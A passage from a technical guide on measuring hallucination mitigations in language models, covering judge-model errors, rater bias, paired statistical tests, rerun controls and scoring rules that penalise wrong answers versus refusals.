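In a before-and-after test, these false-positive rates can make a mitigation look very effective when it has corrected nothing. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. A mitigation shortens its answers but leaves the same 200 wrong. The judge flags 90% of the wrong answers both times, but its false-positive rate falls from 53% to 23%.

| | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Measured rate | True rate |
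|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 180 of 200 | 424 of 800 | 60.4% | 20% |
| After | 180 of 200 | 184 of 800 | 36.4% | 20% |

The measured rate falls by 24 percentage points, entirely because the judge flags fewer correct answers. Few mitigations shorten answers this drastically, but even a much smaller drop in the judge's false-positive rate could account for a typical reported gain.

Longer responses can raise the measured hallucination rate even if the grader makes no mistakes, because many studies count a whole response as a hallucination if it contains a single false claim. If 2% of a model's claims are false, independently of one another, about 10% of its five-claim responses contain an error, compared with 33% of its twenty-claim responses. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in models that answer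 questions about images. Wordy models such as Gemini could look worse when each response got one verdict, but checking claim by claim, which a later section covers, suggested that Gemini was not much more prone to hallucination than GPT. The study compared different models, so differences other than length may have contributed.

### Human raters

Researchers usually check other graders against people, but people also disagree. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, a second rater independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 271 (90.3%). Agreement ranged from 94.1% on HotpotQA to 85.9% on TruthfulQA, where it is often less clear what counts as a false claim. When raters disagree on about one label in ten, an apparent drop of two or three points in the error rate after a mitigation may be due to the choice of rater.

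Raters can also favour a style. A long answer gives them more details to check, and a rater who looks up only the suspicious ones will miss made-up details that sound plausible. If a mitigation makes answers more fluent or confident, raters could therefore find fewer errors even if the answers contain just as many. Asking raters to list and check every factual detail in an answer should reduce this risk, though it takes longer.

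Raters who know which answers come from the improved model may grade them more generously, so the evaluator should hide the source and mix the answers from both versions. Raters may still recognize a version if all its answers open with the same phrase, such as "Based on verified information". The evaluator can delete such stock phrases before the rating, as long as they contain no claim or hedge.

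### Correcting the rate for the judge's mistakes

If an evaluator knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, it's possible to work back from the measured rate to the true one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests. It needs two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of correct answers that it passes, which is one minus the false-positive rate. (Papers that measure accuracy instead of errors swap the two terms.) The measured rate is made up of real errors and false positives:

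measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example above, sensitivity is 0.9 both before and after the mitigation, while specificity rises from 0.47 to 0.77. The corrected rate is (0.604 + 0.47 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.47 − 1) = 0.074 / 0.37 = 20% before the mitigation and 0.134 / 0.67 = 20% after it, so the correction removes the apparent gain.

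This works only if the evaluator measures sensitivity and specificity separately for the answers of each version. Using the "before" values for both would give a rate of minus 45% after the mitigation, which is obviously wrong. Smaller differences are more dangerous because the result looks believable. Suppose the true rate is 20% both before and after the mitigation and sensitivity stays at 0.9, but shorter answers raise specificity from 0.90 to 0.95. The raw rate falls from 26% to 22%. Correcting both with the "before" values gives 20% and 15%, which increases the false gain from 4 to 5 percentage points.

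If sensitivity and specificity are the same for both versions, the judge's mistakes shrink a real gain but can't create one. With a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, a true fall from 40% to 30% is measured as a fall from 42% to 34%. But the evaluator can't assume this. In the table above, the same judge with the same prompt flagged 40% of one model's correct answers and 81% of another's.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which a shared correction ranks two models in the wrong order. The models answered biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. But the judge, Mistral Large, could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with the same values put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with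 a 95% interval entirely below zero. Correcting each score with separate values gave an interval from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead, which includes the true difference but is too wide to show which model is more accurate.

The interval is so wide because the formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is small when the judge is poor, and dividing by a small number magnifies every sampling error. Suppose the judge in the worked example grades 500 answers from the original model, and people grade another 200 to measure the judge's mistakes. The corrected rate then has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. If the team ignored the judge and used the share of errors among the 200 hand-graded answers, the standard error would be about 3 points. Even with GPT-5 mini's overall mistake rates under the factual prompt, the corrected rate has a standard error of about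 4 points.

A method called PPI++ avoids this waste. It starts from the error rate in the hand-graded sample, then adjusts it by part of the difference between the judge's rate on the test answers and its rate on the hand-graded ones. The adjustment is smaller when the judge is worse. PPI++ was the most reliable of the methods that Fiedler compared, but it requires hand-graded answers from each version. In the biology example, where no correction fully made up for the poor judge, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true lead.

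### Rules for refusals and partial answers

Published studies treat refusals in opposite ways. Janiak and colleagues counted a refusal as a hallucination, while Valjakka and colleagues counted "I am not sure" as free of hallucination. The imaginary model from the first section got 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong, and then refused a random half of the questions. Its hallucination rate rises from 40% to 70% if refusals count as hallucinations, and falls to 20% if they don't. Graders should therefore label refusals separately from correct answers and hallucinations.

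Partial answers also need fixed grading rules, since a mitigation may well produce more of them. The table gives one possible set, again for the question about the first US station to show the Canadian series.

| Answer | Label |
|---|---|
| "KVOS-TV, in Bellingham, Washington" | Correct |
| "KVOS-TV, in Chicago" | Correct main answer with a false detail |
| "KVOS-TV or KING-TV" | Incomplete |
| "A station near the Canadian border" | Incomplete |
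| "I don't know" | Refused |
| "I can't confirm this, but it was KING-TV" | Wrong |
| "I think it was KVOS-TV" | Correct, with a hedge |

The false side remark that puts KVOS-TV in Chicago is a hallucination under the wide definition, but the evaluator should report such errors separately from wrong main answers. A mitigation that removes only false side remarks is useful, but less useful than one that corrects main answers. Incomplete answers count as neither correct nor wrong, so a model can't gain by listing candidates or becoming vague. A wrong answer with a caveat still counts as wrong, not as a refusal. A later section covers whether hedges are informative.

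Graders also need a rule for answers cut off by a length limit. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, 258 of the 900 answers ended mid-text, and the judges agreed less with the human rater on these. A mitigation that shortens answers will reduce the number cut off. The simplest solution is to set the limit so high that the model doesn't reach it with or without the mitigation.

### A grading protocol

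The team should write down the labels and the judge's prompt before it sees any results, and try both on answers outside the test. For closed-book questions, the team should tell the judge not to count true additions as errors. For summaries and other tasks based on a supplied source, it may be right to flag claims the source doesn't support.

The judge should grade the answers from both versions of the model in one run, in random order, without knowing which version wrote which. A judge's verdicts can change between runs. When Valjakka and colleagues ran GPT-5 mini a second time with the support-only prompt on the same 900 answers, its false positives rose from 255 to 266. Even a small change like this could distort the comparison if the team graded the original model in one run and the modified one in another.

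People then audit a random sample from each version, say 200 answers to the same questions, without knowing which version produced each answer or how the judge graded it. The sample must include answers that the judge passed, since auditing only flagged answers would reveal false positives but no misses. Two people should label each answer, with a third to settle disagreements. At an error rate of 20%, the sample contains only about 40 wrong answers per version, so the estimate of the judge's sensitivity will be rough. If the audit shows that the judge grades one version much more accurately than the other, the team should rely mainly on the human labels.

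To check for an effect of length, the team can test the original model with an added instruction to answer in one sentence, or in about as many words as the modified model uses. If this does as well as the mitigation, the mitigation adds nothing beyond what a request for brevity would achieve. The team can also cut all answers down to their core, as in the experiment above, and grade them again. Comparing only pairs of answers that happen to have the same length is less reliable, because these may come from unusual questions where the mitigation did very little.

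A gain that disappears in a length-matched comparison can still be real. Janiak and colleagues found that wrong answers tended to be longer than correct ones, and shortening an answer can remove real errors along with harmless detail. If the people auditing the full answers also find fewer false details in the shorter ones, the mitigation has removed some errors, but the team still has to check whether it removed useful content too.

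A second judge, preferably from another developer, should grade the same answers. If the gain appears with only one judge, the mitigation may just suit that judge. Agreement between judges is weaker evidence than it seems, because they can make the same mistakes. Under the factual prompt, the judges from OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with each other slightly more than they agreed with the human rater. Cases where the judges disagree are good candidates for extra human checks. The team should keep these cases out of the random audit sample, because they are harder than average and would make both judges look less accurate than they are.

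## Comparing the same questions before and after the mitigation

Once every response has a label, the simplest comparison is between totals. Suppose the original model receives 1,000 questions, answers 400 correctly and 500 incorrectly, and refuses 100. Two methods, A and B, each cut the errors to 300. Method A ends with 340 correct answers and 360 refusals, and method B with 550 correct answers and 150 refusals.

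The totals don't show which answers changed. Since the original and modified models answered the same questions, the team can compare each question's labels before and after the mitigation. With three possible labels each time, there are nine possible combinations.

| Before | A: correct | A: wrong | A: refused | B: correct | B: wrong | B: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 correct | 340 | 0 | 60 | 385 | 5 | 10 |
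| 500 wrong | 0 | 300 | 200 | 155 | 290 | 55 |
| 100 refused | 0 | 0 | 100 | 10 | 5 | 85 |
| Total after | 340 | 300 | 360 | 550 | 300 | 150 |

Method A never turned a wrong answer into a correct one. Its errors fell only because the model now refuses 200 questions it used to get wrong, and it also refuses 60 it used to get right. If it had refused 260 of the 900 questions the original model answered at random, it would have lost about 116 correct answers. It lost only 60, so something in the system separates right answers from wrong ones to some degree.

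We can't tell from the table whether A added that ability or whether the original model's confidence scores would do as well. A later section explains how to check.

Method B corrected 155 wrong answers and lost only 15 correct ones. Its totals alone would not have shown this. A method that turned 100 of the 400 correct answers into errors, corrected 240 wrong ones, and made the model refuse another 60 could have the same totals of 550, 300 and 150, but it would be worse for users who relied on those 100 answers.

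B produced ten new errors, five on questions the model had answered correctly before the mitigation and five on questions it had refused. That is few enough for someone to read them all. If most concern dates, for example, the team knows where to look for the fault.

### Scores built on the table

*Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) used this kind of table to test whether training had taught models to admit ignorance. Its over-conservativeness score is the modified model's refusal rate on questions that the original model answered correctly. The prudence score is the modified model's refusal rate on questions that neither model answered correctly. The honesty score is the average of prudence and one minus over-conservativeness.

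Method A has a prudence of 50% and an over-conservativeness of 15%, which gives an honesty score of 67.5%. Method B has a prudence of 32.2% and an over-conservativeness of 2.5%, which gives 64.8%. A scores higher even though B gives 210 more correct answers with the same number of errors, because the score doesn't count changes from a wrong answer to a correct one. Yang and colleagues deliberately left these changes out to measure willingness to admit ignorance, and they reported accuracy separately. But a team that compared mitigations by honesty score alone could pick the worse one.

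*Do I Really Know?* proposes Hallucination F1, a measure that rewards corrected answers. It uses three counts: the modified model's correct answers (C), its wrong answers (X), and the questions that the original model answered correctly but the modified model refuses to answer (L, for lost).

precision = C / (C + X)

recall = C / (C + L)

Hallucination F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2C / (2C + X + L)

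Precision here is the share of attempted answers that are correct. Method A has a precision of 53.1% and a recall of 85.0%, so its F1 is 65.4%. Method B has a precision of 64.7% and a recall of 98.2%, so its F1 is 78.0%. The original model is the baseline for recall, so its own recall is 100%, and its F1 is 61.5%. Both methods have a higher F1 than the original model, and B's gain is much larger.

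Oddly, the number of errors a method must avoid to offset each lost correct answer in F1 depends on the original model's results. If a method only adds refusals, F1 rises when the method avoids more than 1 + X/C errors per lost correct answer, with X and C taken from the original model. The threshold is 2.25 errors in this example, but only 1.25 for a model that starts with 800 correct answers and 200 wrong ones. These thresholds follow from the formula and are unrelated to how much harm an error does.

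*Do I Really Know?* tests VeriFY, a mitigation that trains a model to check its own answers. To prepare the training data, the model answers a question, then a related check question written by a larger model, then the original question again in light of the check. In one example, the model answered that Eisenhower was president when the first Peanuts cartoon appeared. When asked who held office in the year the strip began, it answered Truman. Its second answer to the original question no longer matched its first, so the example trains it to abstain. Training can skip the false answers so that the model learns the checking routine without learning the errors.

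The researchers compared VeriFY with two other methods on eight small and mid-sized models. Knowledge probing trains a model to refuse questions that it got wrong in training. With self-consistency, the model gets the same question several times and answers only if at least half of the repeats support its first answer. The table gives results for two of the models on TriviaQA, using the VeriFY variant with the highest F1. The paper doesn't report F1 for the original models, so those values are calculated from the models' counts.

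| Model and method | Correct | Wrong | Correct before, refused now | Hallucination F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, original | 77.0% | 22.0% | – | 87.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B, knowledge probing | 64.3% | 6.9% | 13.4% | 86.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, self-consistency | 74.0% | 11.3% | 4.4% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, VeriFY | 74.7% | 10.0% | 4.5% | 91.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 79.9% | 14.8% | – | 91.5% |
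| Llama-3.1-8B, knowledge probing | 70.2% | 9.5% | 8.8% | 88.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, self-consistency | 58.4% | 2.1% | 21.5% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, VeriFY | 75.8% | 9.7% | 5.3% | 91.0% |

VeriFY had the highest F1 of the three methods on all eight models. It also beat the original model in seven cases, but scored slightly lower than the original on Llama-3.1-8B. A comparison that leaves out the original model can therefore hide that a method hasn't improved the score. VeriFY also reduced the number of correct answers on every model, so it resembles method A more than method B, though its refusals are much better chosen.

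VeriFY's lead over self-consistency was sometimes small on questions from other datasets. With Gemma-2-9B, the best VeriFY variant scored 66.1% on HotpotQA, compared with 65.6% for self-consistency, and 73.9% on Natural Questions, compared with 71.8%.

### Corrections that break correct answers

Methods that rewrite a finished answer can turn correct statements into errors. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) tracked such changes claim by claim in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*. GPT-5.4 first answered 160 questions on heart disease without any retrieved text. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, then split each answer into claims and compared them with passages from European guidelines. When a passage seemed to contradict a claim, GPT-5.4 rewrote the claim and the check ran again, for up to three rounds. Running this process three times with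 each of four ways of retrieving passages gave 1,920 final answers.

In the first round, the checker flagged 606 claims. A manual audit found that 284 were hallucinations, 235 agreed with the guidelines, and the remaining 87 matched a different source or a different version of the guidelines. Many claims appeared in several runs, so the researchers grouped the 606 into 160 distinct claims. Of these, 59 were hallucinations and 75 were correct claims flagged by mistake.

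| What happened to the claim | 59 hallucinations | 75 correct claims |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at the end | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened into a more defensible form | 8 | 17 |
| Rewritten into a new error | 4 | 15 |
| Kept unchanged | 1 | 12 |
| Still flagged after the last round | 6 | 8 |
| Different outcomes in different runs | 2 | 5 |

The procedure fixed 38 hallucinations but turned 15 correct claims into errors. It also weakened 17 correct claims, which is safer but makes the answer less useful. In the final answers, the checker correctly flagged 49 false claims, and rewriting had introduced 17 of them (35%).

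In Masimov and colleagues' study, the number of false claims that the checker found fell from 284 to 49, or about 83%. They describe the overall gain as a fall of roughly an order of magnitude, but they compare 284 false claims with 32 final answers that contained at least one. These figures also leave out errors that the checker missed. A doctor who reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts found five false ones. After adjusting for how they had drawn the sample, the researchers estimated that about 450 of the 14,274 accepted claims were false, with a 95% interval from 95 to 963. If those errors survived into the final answers, total errors fell by about a third, from roughly 740 to 500.

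The procedure in this study rewrote a fixed draft, so any difference between the before and after versions of a claim is due to the procedure. Most other mitigations make the model generate a new answer, which may differ from the old one by chance.

### Testing the changed questions

In 1947 the statistician McNemar introduced a test for paired results like these. To use it, the team first reduces the table to a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the answer is wrong. With method B, 210 questions went from wrong to not wrong, and 10 went the other way. If B had no effect on the error rate, each changed question would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, and a split as uneven as 210 to 10 would almost never occur.

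The test uses only the questions whose result changed. If b questions changed one way and c the other, the exact p-value is twice the probability that b + c tosses of a fair coin give at most min(b, c) heads, capped at 1. The p-value is how often chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

Even a split of almost two to one can fail this test. *BanglishDepYT* (2026) compares two versions of a program for detecting signs of depression in Bengali comments. Across 150 comments, the new version corrected 17 of the old version's errors and made 9 new ones. A fair coin tossed 26 times would give a split at least this uneven about 17% of the time.

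The team should run the test twice, once on errors and once on correct answers. Method A removed 200 errors and added none, but it also lost 60 correct answers and gained none. Both changes are far too large to be due to chance. If the team reported only the first, it could truthfully claim a highly significant drop in hallucinations while leaving out the loss of correct answers.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use a version of McNemar's test to check whether compressing a model has damaged it. They show that treating the two sets of answers as if they came from different questions loses precision. If accuracy is around 50% and about 10% of answers switch between right and wrong, this mistake makes the uncertainty look 2.2 times as large as it is, so real differences can be mistaken for noise.

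When there is no true difference, the standard error of the measured difference is about √(f/N), where N is the number of questions and f is the share that change in either direction. As a rule of thumb, a team needs about 8f/d² questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual significance threshold. If 10% of questions change and the true error rate falls by 3 percentage points, the team needs about 900 questions. If 20% change, it needs about 1,800, because the extra changes are mostly noise. With the 500 questions on rare facts in the sample plan, the team can detect a fall of about 5 points if 15% of those questions change. A pilot run on questions outside the test gives a rough estimate of f.

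Kübler and colleagues also recommend removing questions whose results are unlikely to change, because they cost money to run and add no signal. That makes sense for finding damage from compression, but a test of a mitigation still needs control questions on well-known facts, even though their results rarely change.

### Small groups, related questions and many tests

A subgroup result can be much less certain than it looks. Suppose 40 of the original model's errors concern medicines and the mitigation fixes 8 of them, or 20%. Wilson's method, which works better for small groups than the usual textbook formula, gives a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 35%. If another mitigation fixes 12 of the 40, its interval is about 18% to 45%, so the team can't tell from these figures which one is better on medicines.

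These intervals, like McNemar's test, assume that the questions are independent, but SimpleQA's 119 questions on Colombian municipalities clearly aren't. If a mitigation teaches the model to refuse all questions of this type, the table shows up to 119 changes, though the model has changed in only one way. Rewordings of the same question aren't independent either.

In *ProductWebBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that work on websites, a system broke something that had worked before in 73 of 674 cases (10.8%). Treating the cases as independent gives an interval from 8.7% to 13.4%. Many cases came from the same tasks, though, and accounting for that widens the interval to between 6.8% and 15.6%.

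The bootstrap is a simple way to allow for related questions. The team groups related questions into clusters, draws whole clusters at random with replacement until it has as many as before, and recalculates the change in the error rate. It repeats this a few thousand times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Testing many groups of questions separately also makes false positives more likely. The sample plan has eight groups. If a mitigation does nothing and the team runs one independent test per group, it has about a one in three chance of finding at least one "significant" effect. Holm's method corrects for this by requiring the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/8, the next below 0.05/7, and so on until one fails.

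In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), only two of 40 paired comparisons stayed significant after this correction. One more stayed significant when the correction covered only the 28 comparisons planned in writing beforehand, which is a good reason to keep the list of planned tests short. The correction is less suitable for control questions, where the team is looking for damage, because a strict threshold can make the team miss real harm. For those questions, it's better to report how large the harm could plausibly be.

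### Running the original model again

A model's total score usually varies little from run to run. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) reports five runs for each combination of model and prompt. Within each combination, the highest and lowest scores differed by 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), an unchanged coding system succeeded in 103 of 512 attempts in one session and 97 in another.

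Individual answers are less stable, even on easy questions. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* introduces 544 elementary prompts that test whether models get simple tasks and slight variations of them right every time. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that the best model did this for just over 92% of the groups of related questions. The top twelve models got 99.3% to 100% right at least once.

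Because a model's answers can vary between runs, some errors recorded in one run disappear on a rerun even without a mitigation. Suppose a model always answers 400 of 1,000 questions correctly, always gets 400 wrong, and has a 50% chance on each of the other 200. In one run it makes about 500 errors, about 100 of them on the questions it sometimes gets right. On a rerun, it answers about 50 of those 100 correctly. A mitigation that appears to fix 60 of the 500 errors has therefore fixed only about 10 more than a rerun would without it.

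Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The total stays the same because about 50 of the answers that were correct in the first run are wrong in the second. McNemar's test on all 1,000 questions counts changes in both directions, which cancel out on average, while a team that rechecks only the first run's errors sees only the improvements.

*What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) measures this effect in tests of AI agents with and without "skills", which are packages of written instructions. It selects cases using some trials, then checks them on fresh trials not used in the selection. In cases where the agents had succeeded at least 80% of the time without skills, adding skills seemed to lower their success rate by 16.1 percentage points. In the fresh trials, the drop was only 0.5 points, well within chance. In cases selected because skills seemed to do harm, an apparent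 loss of 56.2 points shrank to 9.9 in the fresh trials. The remaining loss was probably real, since its 95% interval ran from 2.7 to 16.8 points.

Choosing the best version of a method on a set of questions can inflate its gain on those questions for the same reason. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026) compares two versions of a reasoning model. On 120 problems used during development, the chosen version solved 18 that the baseline missed and missed 5 that the baseline solved, a gain of 10.8 points (p = 0.011). The researchers then fixed all the settings and decision rules in writing and tested both versions on 64 new problems. The gain averaged 6.2 points over two runs, and neither run was statistically significant by itself. With so few problems, the true gain could still be 10.8 points, or it could be much smaller. Both versions could make up to three attempts at each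 problem, so extra attempts can't explain the difference between them.

The remedy is again to rerun the unmodified model on the selected questions as a control. If it gets 50 of the 500 questions right on the rerun and the modified model gets 155 right, the mitigation accounts for about 105 of the corrections.

The control is still necessary when the temperature is set to zero, which makes the model always pick its most probable next word. Kübler and colleagues point out that small rounding differences can still change an answer, depending on the hardware, the software or the other requests processed at the same time.

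The control also reflects how much the judge's grades vary between runs, as long as the judge grades both sets of answers together. This variation can be large. In *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a judge model graded the same 100 replies four times and found 57, 46, 49 and 52 of them usable.

The control should run at the same time and with the same settings as the modified model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a baseline rate of 24% from an earlier run and 1.1% from a rerun on the day of a new test. The old answers still gave 24.1% with the current scoring program, so the scoring had not caused the drop. A default setting had switched off the model's written reasoning. Nothing had crashed and the new figures looked plausible, so without the fresh baseline, the researchers could easily have credited the change to their training.

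Running each version several times gives a more stable estimate. The team can score each question by the share of runs in which the model answers it wrongly and compare these shares between the two versions. It should not count five runs of 500 questions as 2,500 questions, because extra runs reduce the randomness in the answers but not in the selection of questions. When bootstrapping the confidence interval, the team should resample questions and keep all runs of each question together. With a fixed budget, adding new questions is usually more informative than running the old ones again, unless the answers vary a lot from run to run.

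## Scoring correct answers, wrong answers and refusals

A team that compares several mitigations usually wants to combine counts of correct answers, wrong answers and refusals into a single score, but the choice of score can reverse the result. Methods A and B from the previous section both give 300 wrong answers per 1,000 questions, and B gives 210 more correct answers than A, yet one widely published hallucination rate rates A much better.

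### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, so refusals and wrong answers both score zero. Suppose a model doesn't know the birthdays of 365 people. If it refuses to answer, it gets no credit. If it guesses a random date for each person, it will get about one right and 364 wrong, and its accuracy will go up.

Kalai and colleagues (*Nature*, April 2026) prove that refusing never gives the highest expected score on a test that gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a refusal. This is because some answer always has a chance above zero of being right, however unsure the model is.

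The proof is half of Kalai and colleagues' explanation of why models hallucinate. The other half concerns pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. They show that producing only true statements is harder than telling true statements from false ones. They turn a model into a classifier by counting a statement as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The share of false statements the model produces is then at least about twice the classifier's error rate on an even mix of true and false statements. Birthdays follow no pattern, so no classifier can reliably recognize correct ones that aren't in the training text, and the model will make errors. In a simplified setting, if 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training text, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This assumes that the model's probabilities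 still match the training text. Later training can change them, for instance by teaching the model to refuse.

Kalai and colleagues argue that later training doesn't remove more of these errors because developers choose their data and methods by benchmark scores, and most benchmarks reward guessing. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, only WildBench gives any real credit for "I don't know". It grades replies to real user requests out of 10. The suggested score is 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user, but 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains hallucinations.

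The proof shows that guessing raises accuracy, and the survey shows that most influential benchmarks use accuracy or something close to it. Neither shows how many of today's hallucinations exist because developers pursued such scores. But a team testing a mitigation only needs to know that scoring by accuracy puts any method that works by refusing at a disadvantage.

The two OpenAI models from the first section are a good example. Kalai and colleagues ran both on SimpleQA again, first with the question alone and then with a note that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should guess if unsure. (They call gpt-5-thinking-mini "GPT-5-mini", and their figures differ somewhat from the ones OpenAI published earlier.)

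| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When the prompt contains only the question, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but makes almost four times as many errors. When both models have to guess, GPT-5-mini has slightly higher accuracy, so its lower accuracy in the first run was due to refusals, not a lack of knowledge.

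The second run also gives a rough idea of how well GPT-5-mini chose which questions to refuse. It answered about 62 more questions per 100 than in the first run but got only about 6 more right. That is a success rate of 9% on the extra questions, compared with 43% on the questions it attempted in the first run. A team can make the same comparison for its own mitigation by adding a run in which the modified model has to guess.

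### What a wrong answer should cost

The usual remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers, as some exams do. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is:

p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero, and so better than refusing, when p is greater than L / (1 + L). If we call this break-even probability t and solve for L, we get the penalty that makes answering worthwhile only above confidence t:

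L = t / (1 − t)

The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75, and 9 for t = 0.9. Plain accuracy corresponds to t = 0, where any guess is worth making.

The penalty also sets how many correct answers a method can lose for each wrong answer it avoids without lowering its score, which is up to three when L = 3. The average score is above zero only if the system's attempted accuracy is higher than t. At t = 0.75, a system that gets 60% of its attempted answers right scores below zero, and would score higher by refusing every question.

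An evaluator can give partial credit for refusals instead of deducting points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues mostly used this version, in which a correct answer gets 1, a refusal gets t and a wrong answer gets 0. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives the deduction version's scores of 1, 0 and −t / (1 − t), so both versions rank systems in the same order.

### Stating the penalty in the prompt

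If the evaluator applies the penalty only after the test, the model can't use it to decide whether an answer with a 60% chance of being right is worth giving. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubric" tests, in which the prompt states how the evaluator will score the answer, for example that refusing earns 75% credit. A closed-rubric test gives only the question.

They tried both on SimpleQA in February 2026, with and without the rule from the first section that a model answers twice and refuses if the answers disagree. Each cell in the table gives the average score without the rule, then with it.

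| Model | Not stated, L = 0 | Not stated, L = 1 | Stated, L = 0 | Stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column is ordinary accuracy, which the rule lowers for all four models. The second column scores the same answers with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, and the rule raises this score for every model. Subtracting the second column from the first gives the error rate. GPT-5's error rate fell from about 44% to 14%, while its correct answers fell from 49% to 42%.

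In the third column, errors carry no penalty, so refusing makes no sense. For these runs, Kalai and colleagues replaced the refusal rule with a prompt that picks the better of the two answers. The small gains show that choosing between two answers helps a little, but they aren't evidence that a refusal rule can raise accuracy.

The second and fourth columns give the most useful comparison for someone testing a mitigation. Stating the penalty raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 without any mitigation. That is about as much as the rule, which calls the model three times per question, achieved when the prompt didn't mention a penalty. With the penalty stated, the rule added only 0.04 for Grok 4 and 0.12 for GPT-5, though it still added 0.09 for Gemini 3 Pro. A team that scores with a penalty should therefore also test the original model with that penalty in its prompt.

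Kalai and colleagues also tried penalties of 3 and 9. The rule helped with these too. Without it, all four models scored below zero, so refusing every question would have scored higher. In all cases but one, the models refused more often as the stated threshold rose, but still not often enough. The study used one set of questions and default settings, and it did not adjust for the cost of the extra calls, so the gains may differ in size on other tests.

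### The scores in use

In the table below, C is the number of correct answers, X is the number of wrong answers, and N is the total number of questions, including those the model refused to answer. The last column gives a way to improve each score without really fixing the hallucination problem.

| Score | Formula | How to improve it without a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | C / N | Guess whenever unsure |
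| Error rate | X / N | Refuse everything |
| Attempted accuracy | C / (C + X) | Answer only the easiest questions |
| SimpleQA's F-score | 2C / (N + C + X) | Guess at fairly low confidence |
| Correct minus wrong | (C − X) / N | Refuse everything, if the score is below zero |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | X / (N − C) | Refuse more, even when the answer would be right |

SimpleQA's F-score is the harmonic mean of accuracy and attempted accuracy, a kind of average that stays low if either is low. Wei and colleagues point out a loophole, which is that a model can improve its score by guessing when it has a 50% chance of being right. Less likely guesses often help too, because one more answer raises the expected F-score if its chance of being right is above half the current F-score. For a model with an F-score of 40%, any guess with a chance above 20% helps.

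The F-score can hide large differences in the number of errors. In Wei and colleagues' results, GPT-4o has an F-score of 38.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 35.0%, but GPT-4o got 60.8% of the questions wrong and Claude only 36.1%. Subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones reverses the order, giving GPT-4o −22.6 points and Claude −7.2. Wei and colleagues mention a score without the loophole, which subtracts a fixed penalty for each wrong answer, though they call the choice of penalty "somewhat arbitrary".

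*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer. The benchmark has 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software. For one question, on the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, the correct answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, and "25" counts as partially correct. The prompt includes an instruction to answer only if confident, but not the numerical penalty. The main score, the Omniscience Index, is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong answers, divided by the total number of questions and multiplied by 100, so it runs from −100 to 100. When the benchmark came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score, 4.8.

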